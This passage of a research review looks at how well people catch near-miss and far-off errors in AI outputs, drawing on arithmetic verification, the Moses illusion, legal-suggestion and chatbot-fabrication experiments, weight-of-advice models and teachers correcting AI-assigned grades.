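The closest wrong answer, 392, is easy to reject for anyone who checks whether the answer should be odd or even. The answer 381 is ten times as far off but passes every check in the table. Someone with a rough estimate of about 400 may accept 481, but someone who notices that 25 × 17 is 425 will know that 481 is too high.

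How easily people detect an error therefore depends on which checks it fails. A large error is more likely to fail the check on size, but distance does little to predict whether it will fail the others. For example, checking whether the answer should be odd or even would expose an error of 1 but not an error of 1,000.

A fourth check, "casting out nines," can catch a near miss but pass a far-off answer. It works by adding up a number's digits until one digit is left. For 23 × 17, the two factors reduce to 5 and 8, whose product is 40, which reduces to 4. The correct answer, 391, also reduces to 4. The near miss 381 reduces to 3, so the check catches it, but the far-off 3,910 reduces to 4 and passes, because adding a zero doesn't change the sum of the digits.

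People seem to be sensitive to parity. Zbrodoff and Logan cite a 1984 study by Krueger and Hallford in which people were quick to reject sums that broke the odd-even rule. Yet students in Campbell and Fugelsang's experiment reported using the rule on only 2.2% of trials. Perhaps a sum with the wrong parity looks wrong to them without their thinking of the rule.

Parity can't explain the whole split effect, though. In Campbell and Tarling's example, 4 + 8 = 13 and 4 + 8 = 17 both give an odd answer where the correct one is even, yet people reject 17 faster.

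For longer sums, the position of the wrong digit may matter more than the size of the error. *Cognitive Processing Strategies for Complex Addition* fitted models to the response times of 22 people and concluded that they checked one column at a time, starting with the units, and stopped at the first mistake. The correct answer to 347 + 225 is 572. Someone who checks this way would reject 573 at the first column but wouldn't reject 672 until the third, although 573 is off by only 1 and 672 by 100.

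### Doing the sum with a wrong answer in view

Someone who doubts an AI's answer may work out the sum herself, usually with that answer still in view. Zbrodoff and Logan tested whether people can ignore a displayed answer while doing this. They showed people equations such as 3 + 4 = 9 and asked them to give the correct sum, aloud or on a keypad, ignoring the answer shown. In each of four experiments, 32 participants completed 512 trials each.

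In the first experiment, half of the displayed answers were correct, and people were 56 milliseconds slower when the answer was false. But they might have been reading the answers on purpose, since half of them were right. The second experiment therefore replaced the correct answers with blanks, so every displayed answer was wrong and people had no reason to look at it. False answers still slowed people by 55 milliseconds. The delay fell to 25 milliseconds when letters replaced the blanks and to 22 milliseconds when symbols did.

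These delays are small compared with the second or so that people needed to give each sum. Accuracy was only one or two percentage points lower when a false answer was displayed. So the experiments show that people can't fully ignore a displayed answer, but not that it often leads them to the wrong sum. Zbrodoff and Logan suggest that putting the answer in a different colour or further from the problem might reduce the interference, and they cite evidence that a gap in time between the two reduces it. A cautious checker could do the sum before looking at the AI's answer.

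Every false answer in these experiments was 2 too high or 2 too low. Zbrodoff and Logan chose this so that the false answers would have the same parity as the correct ones, but as a result we can't learn from these experiments whether a near miss interferes more than a far-off error.

### Wrong names and the Moses illusion

In text, a wrong word can be close in meaning to the right one. The best-known example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

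The Moses illusion was first studied in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes how Erickson and Mattson, who ran that first study, warned participants that some questions might be faulty and included four that were. People who knew the relevant facts still answered as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time. When the researchers turned the questions into statements that people had to judge true or false, the figure fell to 26.5%.

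In their third experiment, Erickson and Mattson varied the wrong name, and the illusion disappeared when they replaced Moses with Nixon. Later accounts disagree about how often people overlooked the other wrong names. Büttner's thesis *Moses and the Ark* (2002), which tabulates two decades of these experiments, gives 35.8% for the original wrong names and 33.2% for others that were similar in meaning. Speckmann and Unkelbach give 52.3%, the same figure as for the first experiment.

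In 1990, van Oostendorp and de Mul compared close and distant names more directly by asking Dutch participants to judge whether statements were true. According to Büttner, participants overlooked 29% of the wrong names that were close in meaning to the right one and 16% of the more distant ones. When they did catch a wrong name, they were faster if it was distant, which resembles the split effect. In a similar true-or-false experiment by van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans in 1997, people overlooked about 25% of similar names and 10% of dissimilar ones.

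Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, explain the illusion by proposing that people compare the parts of a question with what they know and accept it if enough of them fit. Moses is a biblical figure, so he fits a question about the ark well enough for people to accept it, but Nixon does not. This explanation is similar to the recognition account of arithmetic, in which people judge the equation as a whole.

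Kamas and colleagues cite word-by-word reading times from an earlier study in which people spent, if anything, longer on a wrong name when they missed it, which suggests that skimming doesn't explain the misses. Van Oostendorp and de Mul likewise found that people took longer when they missed an error than when they caught it. Time spent on a passage is therefore weak evidence that someone has checked it successfully.

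Closeness in meaning also depends on what a person has recently learned, so it can vary between readers. In another 1990 experiment, van Oostendorp and Kok taught some participants to associate the wrong names with other words from the statements. Büttner reports that people without this training overlooked 17% of distant names and 30% of close ones, while people with it overlooked 32% of distant names.

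A wrong name can also resemble the right one in ways other than meaning. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* asked people about the famous line Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon. Most took the question as valid, although they knew he was a jazz musician. In Büttner's summary of the first experiment, people responded correctly to 91% of questions with an unrelated name, 77% with a name that sounded like the right one, and 67% with a name related in meaning. Büttner doubts that the Armstrong question tests similarity of sound, since the surname alone matches exactly.

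Carelessness doesn't explain the illusion either. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students a multiple-choice test in which "can't say" was always an option, and the students still fell for 49% of the faulty questions. Paying people for correct answers in later experiments reduced the illusion only slightly. Instructions may help more. When van Jaarsveld and colleagues stressed accuracy, people overlooked 18.3% of the errors, compared with 32.9% when the instructions balanced speed and accuracy.

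But people can also miss fewer errors because they have become more willing to say "wrong". Kamas and colleagues had participants study the correct facts beforehand with one word in capitals. Those who had studied "NOAH" in capitals later missed 24% of the wrong names, compared with 33% for those who had studied "TWO" in capitals. But the "NOAH" group also rejected slightly more of the sound questions, and the groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong questions from sound ones. Highlighting key facts for a checker could similarly make them more willing to say "wrong".

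### How far this applies to AI outputs

In most of these experiments, people already knew the correct answers. Adults know what 4 + 8 is, and researchers who study the Moses illusion often test what participants know and exclude questions about facts they don't know. But people often ask an AI about things they don't know, and then even a far-off error can look plausible.

The experiments also show people one short claim at a time and warn them to expect errors, and often about half of the claims contain one. A ten-page AI report, by contrast, may contain a single wrong name, and the reader doesn't know which sentence to doubt. An error's position in the text can also matter. Büttner reports that when Baker and Wagner asked people in 1987 to underline false information in short paragraphs, participants caught 80% of the errors in main clauses but 69% of those in subordinate clauses.

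A longer text can also make a wrong word seem more fitting. In 1993, Barton and Sanford asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. In one version of the experiment, only 26% noticed the problem when the question was about a plane crash, compared with 80% for a bicycle crash. "Survivors" was equally wrong in both cases, but it was harder to notice with a plane crash, where people expect deaths and burials. An AI that gets one fact wrong may write several paragraphs that agree with it, which could hide a large error in the same way.

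Errors may also be harder to notice in text that is easy to read. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* found that people were better at noticing faulty questions when the font was hard to read, although they also answered fewer of the sound questions correctly. AI systems usually write smoothly, so readers may be less likely to stop at an error, but this is an inference because the experiments didn't vary prose style.

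Finally, the arithmetic experiments measure decisions that take a second or two, from people who can use only their own memory. A person checking an AI report can use a calculator or look up a source, which may take minutes, so the 23 milliseconds she saves by rejecting a far-off product make no practical difference. It matters more whether an error makes her suspicious enough to look it up, because a search for who built the ark would rule out Moses as easily as Nixon.

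## Do people overlook near-miss AI errors more often than far-off ones?

People overlooked near misses more often than far-off errors in two experiments that varied how wrong an AI's output was. Sekwenz and colleagues tested suggestions about the law, and Nahar and colleagues tested a chatbot's answers to general questions. The gap was larger in the legal experiment, but only when the AI recommended a single answer. When people could instead read arguments for several answers, they did about equally well whatever kind of error the AI had made.

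### Wrong suggestions about the law

Sekwenz and colleagues asked 450 people living in Germany to report illegal posts in a mock social media feed. Participants picked the provision of German law that each post broke, using a form modelled on Facebook's. They earned £1.60, plus a bonus of up to £2.00 for choosing correctly and explaining their choice well.

The researchers divided participants into three groups of 150. One group worked without AI. The second saw a single provision highlighted, with a short rationale. The third saw no highlight but could read arguments for and against several provisions. When the AI was wrong, both interfaces favoured the same wrong provision, one by highlighting it and the other by giving it stronger arguments.

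Each participant with AI help got one correct suggestion and one wrong one, which was a near miss, overbroad or out of scope. For example, a post that calls refugees an infestation breaks the law against incitement to hatred. For that post, the near miss might be the law against public incitement to crime, the overbroad suggestion the law against insult, and the out-of-scope suggestion the law against forging data.

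When the AI was wrong, 46.0% of people with the single recommendation chose the right provision, compared with 74.0% of people with the arguments. When the AI was right, the figures were 86.7% and 82.0%, and that difference was not statistically significant.

Near misses did the most damage. With the single recommendation, the odds of choosing the right provision were 10.34 times as high after an out-of-scope suggestion as after a near miss, and 2.71 times as high after an overbroad one. (Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 75% means odds of 3.)

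These ratios and the group sizes are enough to estimate accuracy for each type of error. If 23% of people are right after a near miss, their odds of being right are about 0.3. Multiplying by 2.71 gives odds of about 0.8, or 44%, and multiplying by 10.34 gives odds of about 3, or 75%. The three groups had 52, 54 and 44 people, so about 69 of the 150 would be right, which matches the reported 46.0%. The same method works for the group with arguments.

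| AI suggestion | Right provision chosen, single recommendation | Right provision chosen, arguments for several |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Near miss | about 23% | about 76% |
| Overbroad | about 44% | about 78% |
| Out of scope | about 75% | about 70% |
| All wrong suggestions | 46.0% | 74.0% |

The three middle rows are estimates, rough because the original analysis also adjusted for which legal case each person saw. With about 50 people in each group, the 52-point gap between near misses and out-of-scope suggestions has a 95% margin of error of about 17 points. The 21-point gap between near misses and overbroad suggestions has a similar margin, so that gap is much less certain.

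The share of people who chose the right provision can also understate how many caught the error, because someone who rejected a near miss and then picked another wrong provision still counts as incorrect. With the single recommendation, people therefore detected at least 23% of near misses and at least 75% of out-of-scope errors. This group abandoned a correct suggestion 13.3% of the time. With that as the false-alarm rate, d′ is at least 0.4 for near misses and at least 1.8 for out-of-scope errors.

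Some participants might have confused the two provisions even without an AI. The accuracy tests compare the two AI groups and leave out the group that worked alone, so we can't tell from them how many people the AI misled. But about 76% of the people who saw arguments chose correctly despite a near miss, which suggests that most people could tell the provisions apart when prompted to try.

Sekwenz and colleagues also scored each person's final choice on their 0-to-3 distance scale. With the single recommendation, final choices tended to be closer to the correct provision after an out-of-scope suggestion than after a near miss, mostly because more people were exactly right. If everyone who was wrong had accepted the AI's suggestion, the average scores would be almost equal, at 0.77 after near misses (77% of people scoring 1) and 0.75 after out-of-scope suggestions (25% scoring 3).

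### What the arguments changed

The arguments helped most against near misses, raising accuracy from about 23% to 76%. They also helped against overbroad suggestions, with no statistically significant difference between the two benefits. The estimates show no benefit against out-of-scope suggestions.

Sekwenz and colleagues describe the odds ratio of 10.34 as independent of the interface, but it applies only to the single-recommendation interface, because their regression includes interaction terms that let the effect of each error type differ between interfaces. For the group with arguments, the odds ratio is 10.34 multiplied by an interaction term of 0.07, or about 0.7. People in this group were therefore slightly less likely to be right after an out-of-scope suggestion than after a near miss, but the groups are too small to establish such a slight difference.

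The same terms cast doubt on the claim that the arguments helped with all three types of error. The arguments multiplied the odds of being right by 10.96 for near misses, but by about 0.8 (10.96 × 0.07) for out-of-scope errors, which would be a slight disadvantage.

The argument interface both added arguments and removed the highlighted recommendation, so it isn't clear which change helped. Removing the highlight might have been enough. Many of the competing provisions had only weak or placeholder arguments, so participants may have relied mainly on their own reading of the post. That would explain why their accuracy differed by only 8 points between right and wrong suggestions. A fourth group with a plain list and no highlight, or a comparison with the people who worked alone, could test this.

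The arguments raised accuracy by 28 points when the AI was wrong and may have lowered it by 4.7 points when the AI was right. If both figures are accurate, the arguments improve overall accuracy when the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven. That threshold would be about one in twelve if all the AI's errors were near misses. If all its errors were out of scope, the arguments might never improve overall accuracy.

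Better choices of provision did not make the reports better in other ways. Two trained raters scored participants' written explanations, and neither the interface nor the type of error reliably affected the scores. After overbroad suggestions, 81.5% of people with the single recommendation and 91.7% of those with arguments chose a severe action such as removing the post, but the difference was not statistically significant.

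For the out-of-scope errors, all of the people with arguments and 95.5% of the others failed to route the report as out of scope. These figures probably overstate how many people handled the errors incorrectly, because the posts were illegal, which gave people who recognised the AI's mistake little reason to use that route. Sekwenz and colleagues attribute the result to a limitation of the measure or the interface.

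### Are the legal errors really near and far?

The three types of legal error differ in kind as well as distance. An overbroad suggestion is wrong because it covers too much, while a near miss names a different but related offence. This makes the scale inconsistent, because the distance between two provisions can depend on which one is correct. The law against inciting crime counts as a near miss for a post that incites hatred, but the law against inciting hatred counts as overbroad for a post that incites crime.

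The scale is weakest for the posts that sold drugs, which about a fifth of the participants with AI help saw. The correct choice for these posts was the catch-all category "Something else". In their examples, the researchers treat incitement to crime as a near miss for this category and prohibited symbols as out of scope, but it's hard to see why a drug advertisement is closer to incitement than to prohibited symbols.

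Some out-of-scope labels were also shocking. One example, for a post showing a banned flag, was the law against child pornography. A participant might reject that label because the accusation is so serious, regardless of how far the label is from the correct one.

The rationale beside the single recommendation may also have mattered. A rationale for a near miss can cite things that are in the post, such as a threat, while one for an out-of-scope provision has little to cite. Participants may therefore have caught out-of-scope errors by noticing a poor rationale. People could catch real AI errors this way too, but some of the gap would then come from the rationale rather than the distance between the provisions.

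The result is still useful. Near misses were much harder to overcome than out-of-scope errors, and the difference also appears when the analysis compares each person's accuracy after a wrong suggestion with their accuracy after a correct one. But this is stronger evidence that plausible legal errors mislead people than that errors become easier to catch with each extra step of distance.

### Minor and major fabrications

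Nahar and colleagues ran the earlier experiment in January 2024. They measured distance more loosely, but each person judged 12 errors instead of one. They showed 419 people in the United States 18 questions with answers written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. Six answers were correct, six contained a minor fabrication and six contained a major one. Participants rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), and rating a false answer 1 or 2 counted as catching it.

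About half of the participants saw a warning, modelled on ChatGPT's, with every answer, saying that it might contain inaccurate information. These participants caught 31.76% of the minor fabrications and 57.39% of the major ones, compared with 25.28% and 48.39% for those who saw no warning.

The warning helped with both kinds of error but didn't close the gap between them, which was 23 points without the warning and 26 with it. The gap in d′ barely changed, from about 0.63 to 0.66. The warning doesn't seem to have made people suspicious of everything, because correct answers were rated 3.98 on average without it and 4.00 with it.

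Nahar and colleagues set chance performance at 40% because two of the five ratings counted as catching an error. By that standard, participants did worse than chance on minor fabrications. But someone choosing ratings at random would also call 40% of the correct answers inaccurate, while participants did so at most 27.72% of the time, since they rated 72.28% of correct answers as accurate.

That upper limit is very close to the 28.56% of minor fabrications that the two groups together caught. If participants had rejected every correct answer they didn't accept, their d′ for minor fabrications would be almost zero. But they probably rated some of those answers "unsure", and the average ratings were 3.99 for correct answers, 3.21 for minor fabrications and 2.43 for major ones. People could therefore tell minor fabrications from correct answers, but not well.

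The scoring also counted a minor fabrication as missed if a person rated it "unsure", and the average rating for these answers was close to "unsure". At work, someone with that much doubt might look the answer up. The low detection rate therefore doesn't mean that people fully believed the three quarters of minor fabrications counted as missed.

Participants could also like, dislike or share each answer. They liked 52% of the minor fabrications and 34% of the major ones, which they found less believable. But the sharing rates, 12.3% for minor fabrications and 11.4% for major ones, did not differ significantly.

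When asked why they had judged answers false, 71% of participants mentioned claims that couldn't be verified, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. An answer that lacks common sense fails a plausibility check, which fits the laboratory findings on the split effect and the Moses illusion. But participants gave their reasons once, at the end, so we don't know which errors they had in mind.

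The difference in detection came partly from how Nahar and colleagues defined the two kinds of fabrication. Minor ones were meant to be subtle enough not to be instantly identifiable, and major ones to be substantial and noticeable. The major ones also added content and changed the tone, as in the answer about the colour of the sun. The experiment shows that people catch flagrant fabrications more often than subtle ones, but not how much of the difference is due to distance from the correct answer.

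Perhaps more surprisingly, people who received no warning missed just over half of the major fabrications, which the researchers had designed to be noticeable. One reason may be that fluent prose and citations can hide factual mistakes from evaluators, as Oliveira and colleagues conclude from their own tests of several language models.

### Errors with the same distance but different detection rates

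Distance can't fully explain which errors people overlook, because they catch some kinds of error more easily than others at the same distance. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) showed people cloudy images containing ten small letter-like shapes and asked whether any was a perfect T, with its crossbar exactly centred. The other shapes had off-centre crossbars and looked more like Ls.

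A simulated AI helped by drawing a box around any T it detected. It could make a false detection by boxing an L in an image with no T, or miss a T and draw no box. (The researchers call a false detection a "false alarm", a term this report uses differently.) The answer is either "present" or "absent", so both errors are equally far from the truth on that scale.

People caught false detections far more often than missed targets. The table shows results from an experiment in which the two types of error were equally common.

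| Accuracy of the simulated AI | False detections caught | Missed targets found |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 89% | 52% |

Missed targets are harder to catch than false detections because a person has to search the whole image with nothing to guide her, whereas she can check a false detection just by looking at the letter in the box. The boxed L was a near miss in shape, since it resembled a T, but most people still caught it because the box showed them where to look.

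People without any AI found about 74% of the targets. People with the AI found fewer of the targets it had missed, even though the researchers had recruited workers with a record of good performance. When the AI didn't draw a box around a target, some people apparently searched less thoroughly than they would have alone.

The difference persisted when Matzen and colleagues gave people only one type of error, so it wasn't caused by people concentrating on the easier one. In that experiment, which did not require participants to have the same record of good performance, people caught 64% to 78% of false detections and 37% to 48% of missed targets. When the researchers mixed the two types of error, the difference was not significant in one case. The AI in that case was right 70% of the time and made mostly false detections, and people caught 58% of the false detections and 44% of the missed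 targets.

Omissions in text may be hard to catch for the same reason. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well people and language models spot flaws in an AI's written reasoning. Both had more trouble detecting omissions than contradictions or invented facts. Unlike a contradiction, an omission isn't on the page, so a reader can notice it only if she knows what should have been there.

An omission can be a near miss or a far-off error, depending on how much is left out. A medical summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy might differ from the correct version by one line, and one that leaves out the patient's surgical history might differ by a page. A reader who doesn't know the patient may notice neither omission. An experiment that used omissions as its near misses and inventions as its far-off errors would therefore exaggerate the effect of distance.

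### Warnings and rare errors

Nahar and colleagues used a general warning. Matzen and colleagues tried a more specific one, telling some participants to look out for missed targets. These participants found only 30% to 32% of the missed targets, no better than participants who had heard a warning about errors in general.

A different instruction did help. People told that images without a T were the most important to classify correctly, whatever the AI indicated, found 51% of the targets the AI missed when it was 70% accurate. People told that all images were equally important found 28%. The advantage was smaller with more accurate AIs. The instruction probably worked because it led people to check the images without a box, where the missed targets were. For near misses in text, it might similarly help to name the details that need checking, such as dates and doses, instead of warning that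 the text may contain subtle errors, but this is a guess because the image task had no near misses of this kind.

Half of the suggestions in the legal experiment and two thirds of the answers in the chatbot experiment were wrong, far more than in most real work. Matzen and colleagues varied the AI's accuracy from 50% to 95% and found that people caught significantly fewer false detections from the most accurate AI than from the least accurate one. These were the easy errors, which people could catch by looking inside a box.

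People may therefore overlook more errors of every kind when an AI is usually right. It's harder to predict how the gap between near misses and far-off errors would change. If people stopped reading the output properly, they might overlook far-off errors too, and the gap would shrink. If far-off errors still stood out at a glance, people would mainly overlook more near misses, and the gap would grow.

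However, the effect of rarity was inconsistent. In a later experiment where two thirds of the errors were false detections, people caught 58% of them when the AI was 70% accurate and 89% when it was 90% accurate.

### How long people spend on wrong outputs

Checking times can show whether someone missed an error because she didn't look or because she looked and failed to find it. Matzen and colleagues timed every decision. When all the errors were false detections, people who wrongly accepted one answered faster than people who rejected it, so they had probably not examined the letter in the box. When all the errors were missed targets, people took about as long when they failed to find the T as when they found it, which suggests that they had searched and missed it.

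People could overlook a near miss in a legal suggestion or a chatbot's answer because they accept it quickly, or because they study it and still find nothing wrong. A reminder or a forced pause might help in the first case. In the second, people need a source or a tool to check the answer against.

Neither experiment on distance can settle this. Nahar and colleagues report only the time for the whole task, about 13 minutes for 18 answers, or roughly 43 seconds per answer. They don't give separate times for correct answers and the two kinds of fabrication.

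Sekwenz and colleagues analysed decision times only for posts where the AI was right. The median time per post was 204 seconds with the single recommendation and 236 seconds with the arguments. This difference is uncertain, as it narrowly missed statistical significance in their main analysis (p = 0.064) and narrowly reached it in a second test only for slower decisions with the arguments (p = 0.0498).

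The half minute may also have little to do with catching errors, because people given the arguments had more to read whether or not they doubted the AI.

Data from other experiments might show whether near misses slow people down. *HoT* (2025) timed people as they checked language models' answers to maths word problems and reading questions, to see whether highlighting key facts made checking faster. It reports the average time for each format and gives accuracy separately for right and wrong answers. The answers to the maths problems are numbers, so a researcher with the individual responses could calculate how far each wrong answer was from the correct one, then test whether people took longer to reject the closer ones.

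## How far does a wrong AI estimate pull a person's own estimate?

When an AI's answer is a number, a person can partly accept it. If the office manager expects the lunches to cost £500 and the AI says £600, she might settle on £530. A detection rate can't describe this partial shift, so researchers measure how far her estimate moved toward the AI's.

People seem to move a roughly constant fraction of the way towards an estimate they are given, which would mean that larger errors pull them further. But the best evidence for this comes from estimates that were nearly correct. Experiments with teachers and radiologists suggest that wrong scores pull experts too, though these experiments provide little evidence on whether the size of the error matters.

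### Weight of advice

Researchers usually measure how far advice shifts an estimate with a judge-advisor experiment, in which a participant makes an estimate, sees one from an adviser (a person or an AI), and then makes a final estimate. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier versions in which people estimated the year the Suez Canal opened or a stranger's weight from a photograph.

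The weight of advice is the fraction of the gap that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

The manager's weight is (530 − 500) / (600 − 500) = 0.3. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it. Love and colleagues report that studies typically find an average of about 0.3, so people tend to favour their own estimates. The weight was higher in a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), at 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert.

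People can reach the same average weight in different ways. Soll and Larrick, whose work Love and colleagues describe, pointed out that someone who ignores advice 70% of the time and adopts it 30% of the time averages 0.3, the same as someone who always moves 30% of the way towards it. If a manager's own estimate was £500 and the AI's was £4,750, always moving 30% of the way would give £1,775 every time, while switching between ignoring and adopting would give £500 on most days and £4,750 on the others.

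### Advice distance and residual error

The formula doesn't include the correct answer. It measures the person's response to advice distance, which depends on both her own error and the AI's:

advice − first = (advice − truth) − (first − truth)

The distance between the AI's advice and a person's own estimate therefore tracks the AI's error only when the person's own error is small compared with the AI's. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and a person first estimates 98. Advice of 108 is wrong by 8 and is 10 away from her estimate, while advice of 198 is wrong by 98 and is 100 away, so the two distances nearly agree. But when her own error is larger, a near miss can be closer to her estimate than the correct answer is, as £485 was for the manager who guessed £500. If she doubts advice more the further it is from her estimate, she will then doubt the correct answer more than the near miss.

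The residual error is a weighted average of the two errors:

final − truth = (1 − weight) × her error + weight × the AI's error

With a first estimate of 98, advice of 108 and a weight of 0.3, her final estimate is 101. The advice was wrong by 8, yet it reduced her error from 2 to 1, because she was too low and the AI was too high. Advice of 92 is also wrong by 8, but it would move her estimate to 96.2 and nearly double her error. So an AI error of the same size can help or harm her, depending on its direction.

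If she gives advice of 198 the same weight, her estimate moves to 128, an error of 28. If she finds 198 suspicious and gives it a weight of only 0.05, she ends up at 103, an error of 3. The harm from a far-off error therefore depends heavily on whether people give distant advice less weight.

A second AI could pull a person's estimate further off if it made the same mistake as the first. When participants in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* saw recommendations from two AIs at once, their final forecasts gave a weight of 0.37 to one, 0.28 to the other and 0.35 to their own first forecast. If people kept to these weights, a mistake shared by both AIs would have a weight of 0.65, so a person who first forecast 98 would move to 104.5 if both AIs recommended 108.

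### Why earlier studies disagree about distance

Love and colleagues summarise three studies with conflicting findings on whether people give more weight to advice that is close to their own estimate. Yaniv (2004) asked people to date events from the last 300 years and found that they gave more weight to advice close to their first estimate. Mesbah and colleagues found that people gave more weight to distant advice. Logg and colleagues (2019) found no effect of distance.

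A person who sees an estimate far from her own may doubt the adviser and move a smaller fraction of the way toward it, or she may doubt herself and move a larger fraction. Love and colleagues suggest that all three studies may have included people of both kinds, as well as people who always moved the same fraction. Each study averaged over its participants, so its conclusion would depend on which kind was most common.

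In a study that compares people whose first estimates are at different distances from the advice, differences in knowledge could also look like an effect of distance. People who know little about a subject often start far from good advice and have good reason to follow it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants chose a pension portfolio and could revise it after seeing an AI's recommendation. Those whose first portfolio was clearly worse than the recommended one gave the recommendation 0.131 more weight.

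The calculated weight can be far off when the advice is close to the first estimate. Suppose a person first estimates 50, the AI estimates 51, and she means to move 30% of the way, to 50.3. If her hand slips by 3 on a slider, she lands on 53.3 or 47.3, which gives a weight of 3.3 or −2.7. Researchers often replace weights above 1 with 1 and weights below 0 with 0. The two weights then average 0.5 instead of 0.3, so close advice would seem to have more influence than distant advice even if she meant to move 30% of the way toward both.

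In the experiment by Love and colleagues, 26% of the weights fell outside the range from 0 to 1. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* reduces this problem by excluding cases where the advice was within five units of the first forecast.

Some studies report how far people moved instead of what fraction of the gap they closed. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people who started further from an AI's ranking moved further towards it (a correlation of 0.40), although they judged its advice less favourably. This doesn't mean that distant advice carried more weight, because someone who always moves 30% of the way will move 3 units when the advice is 10 units away and 30 units when it is 100 units away.

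### Many judgements from each person

Love and colleagues collected many similar judgements from each of their 89 participants, so they did not have to average over people. Participants saw a display of blue and orange pixels and estimated the share of each colour on a slider from 35% to 65%. A program then recommended an answer, and participants made a second estimate before seeing the true figure. Each person made 105 pairs of estimates, a fifth of them without a recommendation.

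At first, the recommendations were within 1.5 percentage points of the truth. For 20 trials in the middle, they could be wrong by up to 10 points, and then they became accurate again.

| Phase | Average error of first estimate | Average error of recommendation | Average error of final estimate | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 |
| Less accurate | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 |
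| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 |

Love and colleagues compared three models of how far each person moved their estimate toward the advice. In the first, the person always moves the same fraction of the distance between the two. In the second, the movement grows with the square of the distance, so distant advice carries more weight. In the third, it grows with the square root, so distant advice carries less. The next table shows how many people each model fitted best in the two accurate phases.

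| Model | First phase | Last phase | Both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight at every distance | 63 | 50 | 36 |
| More weight for distant advice | 16 | 22 | 4 |
| Less weight for distant advice | 10 | 17 | 0 |

Simple averaging was the best-fitting model for most people in each phase, and for 77 of the 89 in at least one phase. However, the best-fitting model for 49 people differed between the first and last phases. Their strategies may have changed, or the models may be hard to tell apart with this amount of data. Either way, sorting people into permanent types would be a mistake.

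These counts are also weaker evidence about AI errors than they seem, because they come from the phases in which the recommendation was almost correct. In those phases, the distance between the recommendation and a person's first estimate was mostly that person's own error. Love and colleagues excluded the middle phase from the counts because it had fewer trials and people's trust was changing quickly.

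The first recommendation of the middle phase is more informative, because participants had learned to expect accurate advice and had to respond to a surprising figure before seeing that it was wrong. The average weight fell from 0.59 on the previous trial to 0.50. That drop was barely statistically significant (p = 0.034), and a Bayesian test gave almost no evidence either way. Most of the fall to 0.32 therefore seems to have come after people saw the errors.

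On average, the bad recommendations didn't make people's estimates worse. Final estimates in the middle phase were off by 2.75 points, compared with 2.91 for first estimates. People gave the recommendations less weight, and some of the AI's errors would have cancelled out people's own errors, as in the example of 98 and 108.

If a person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the best weight for the AI's estimate is roughly the person's squared error divided by the sum of the two squared errors. Using the averages in the table, that weight is about 0.94 in the first phase and 0.25 in the middle phase. People gave accurate advice far too little weight and poor advice slightly too much. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* also finds that people adapt to advice but fall short of the best weighting. People differ so much in how well they weight advice that poor weighting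 can cancel out the entire benefit of a good adviser.

### When a middling error does the most harm

No recommendation in the pixel experiment was absurd, since the largest errors were 10 points on a 30-point scale. Suppose, for illustration, that people do give much less weight to wilder advice, and that the weight is 0.3·exp(−d/40) for advice at a distance d from their first estimate. This weight falls from 0.3 towards zero as d grows.

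The pull is the distance d multiplied by the weight, or 0.3·d·exp(−d/40). Its slope, 0.3·exp(−d/40)·(1 − d/40), is positive below d = 40 and negative above it, so the pull is greatest at a distance of 40. The table again uses a true value of 100 and a first estimate of 98.

| Advice | Advice distance | Weight | Pull | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 10 | 0.234 | 2.3 | 100.3 |
| 138 | 40 | 0.110 | 4.4 | 102.4 |
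| 198 | 100 | 0.025 | 2.5 | 100.5 |
| 298 | 200 | 0.002 | 0.4 | 98.4 |

Only the advice of 138 leaves her further from the truth than she was at the start. With this formula, any advice between about 123 and 158 would do the same. Smaller errors don't pull her far enough to do harm, and she mostly ignores larger ones.

A peak like this requires the weight people give to advice to fall faster than its distance grows. In the square-root model that Love and colleagues tested, distant advice carries less weight, but advice four times as far away still pulls a person twice as far. The pull keeps growing with distance in all three of their models, so their comparison could not have revealed a peak. An experiment to look for one would need advice ranging from slightly wrong to ridiculous.

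### Teachers who correct a wrong grade

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, studied how far experts correct a plainly wrong score. They showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one student exercise with five answers and a list of which answers were correct. The exercise already had a score of 5 out of 10. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given this score, and the rest that an AI had.

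The score was always three points away from the fair score, which was 8 in the harsh version (four of the five answers correct) and 2 in the lenient version (one correct). Teachers then gave their own score, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

| Version | Average gap, colleague's score | Average gap, AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

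A teacher who left the score alone would have a gap of 3. The average gaps were 36% to 54% smaller than that, even though the list made the fair score easy to work out.

The AI label made teachers' corrections of harsh scores worse. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the label widened the gap by 0.30 points (22%) after adjusting for differences between teachers. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points (about 14%). For lenient scores, the label made no statistically significant difference.

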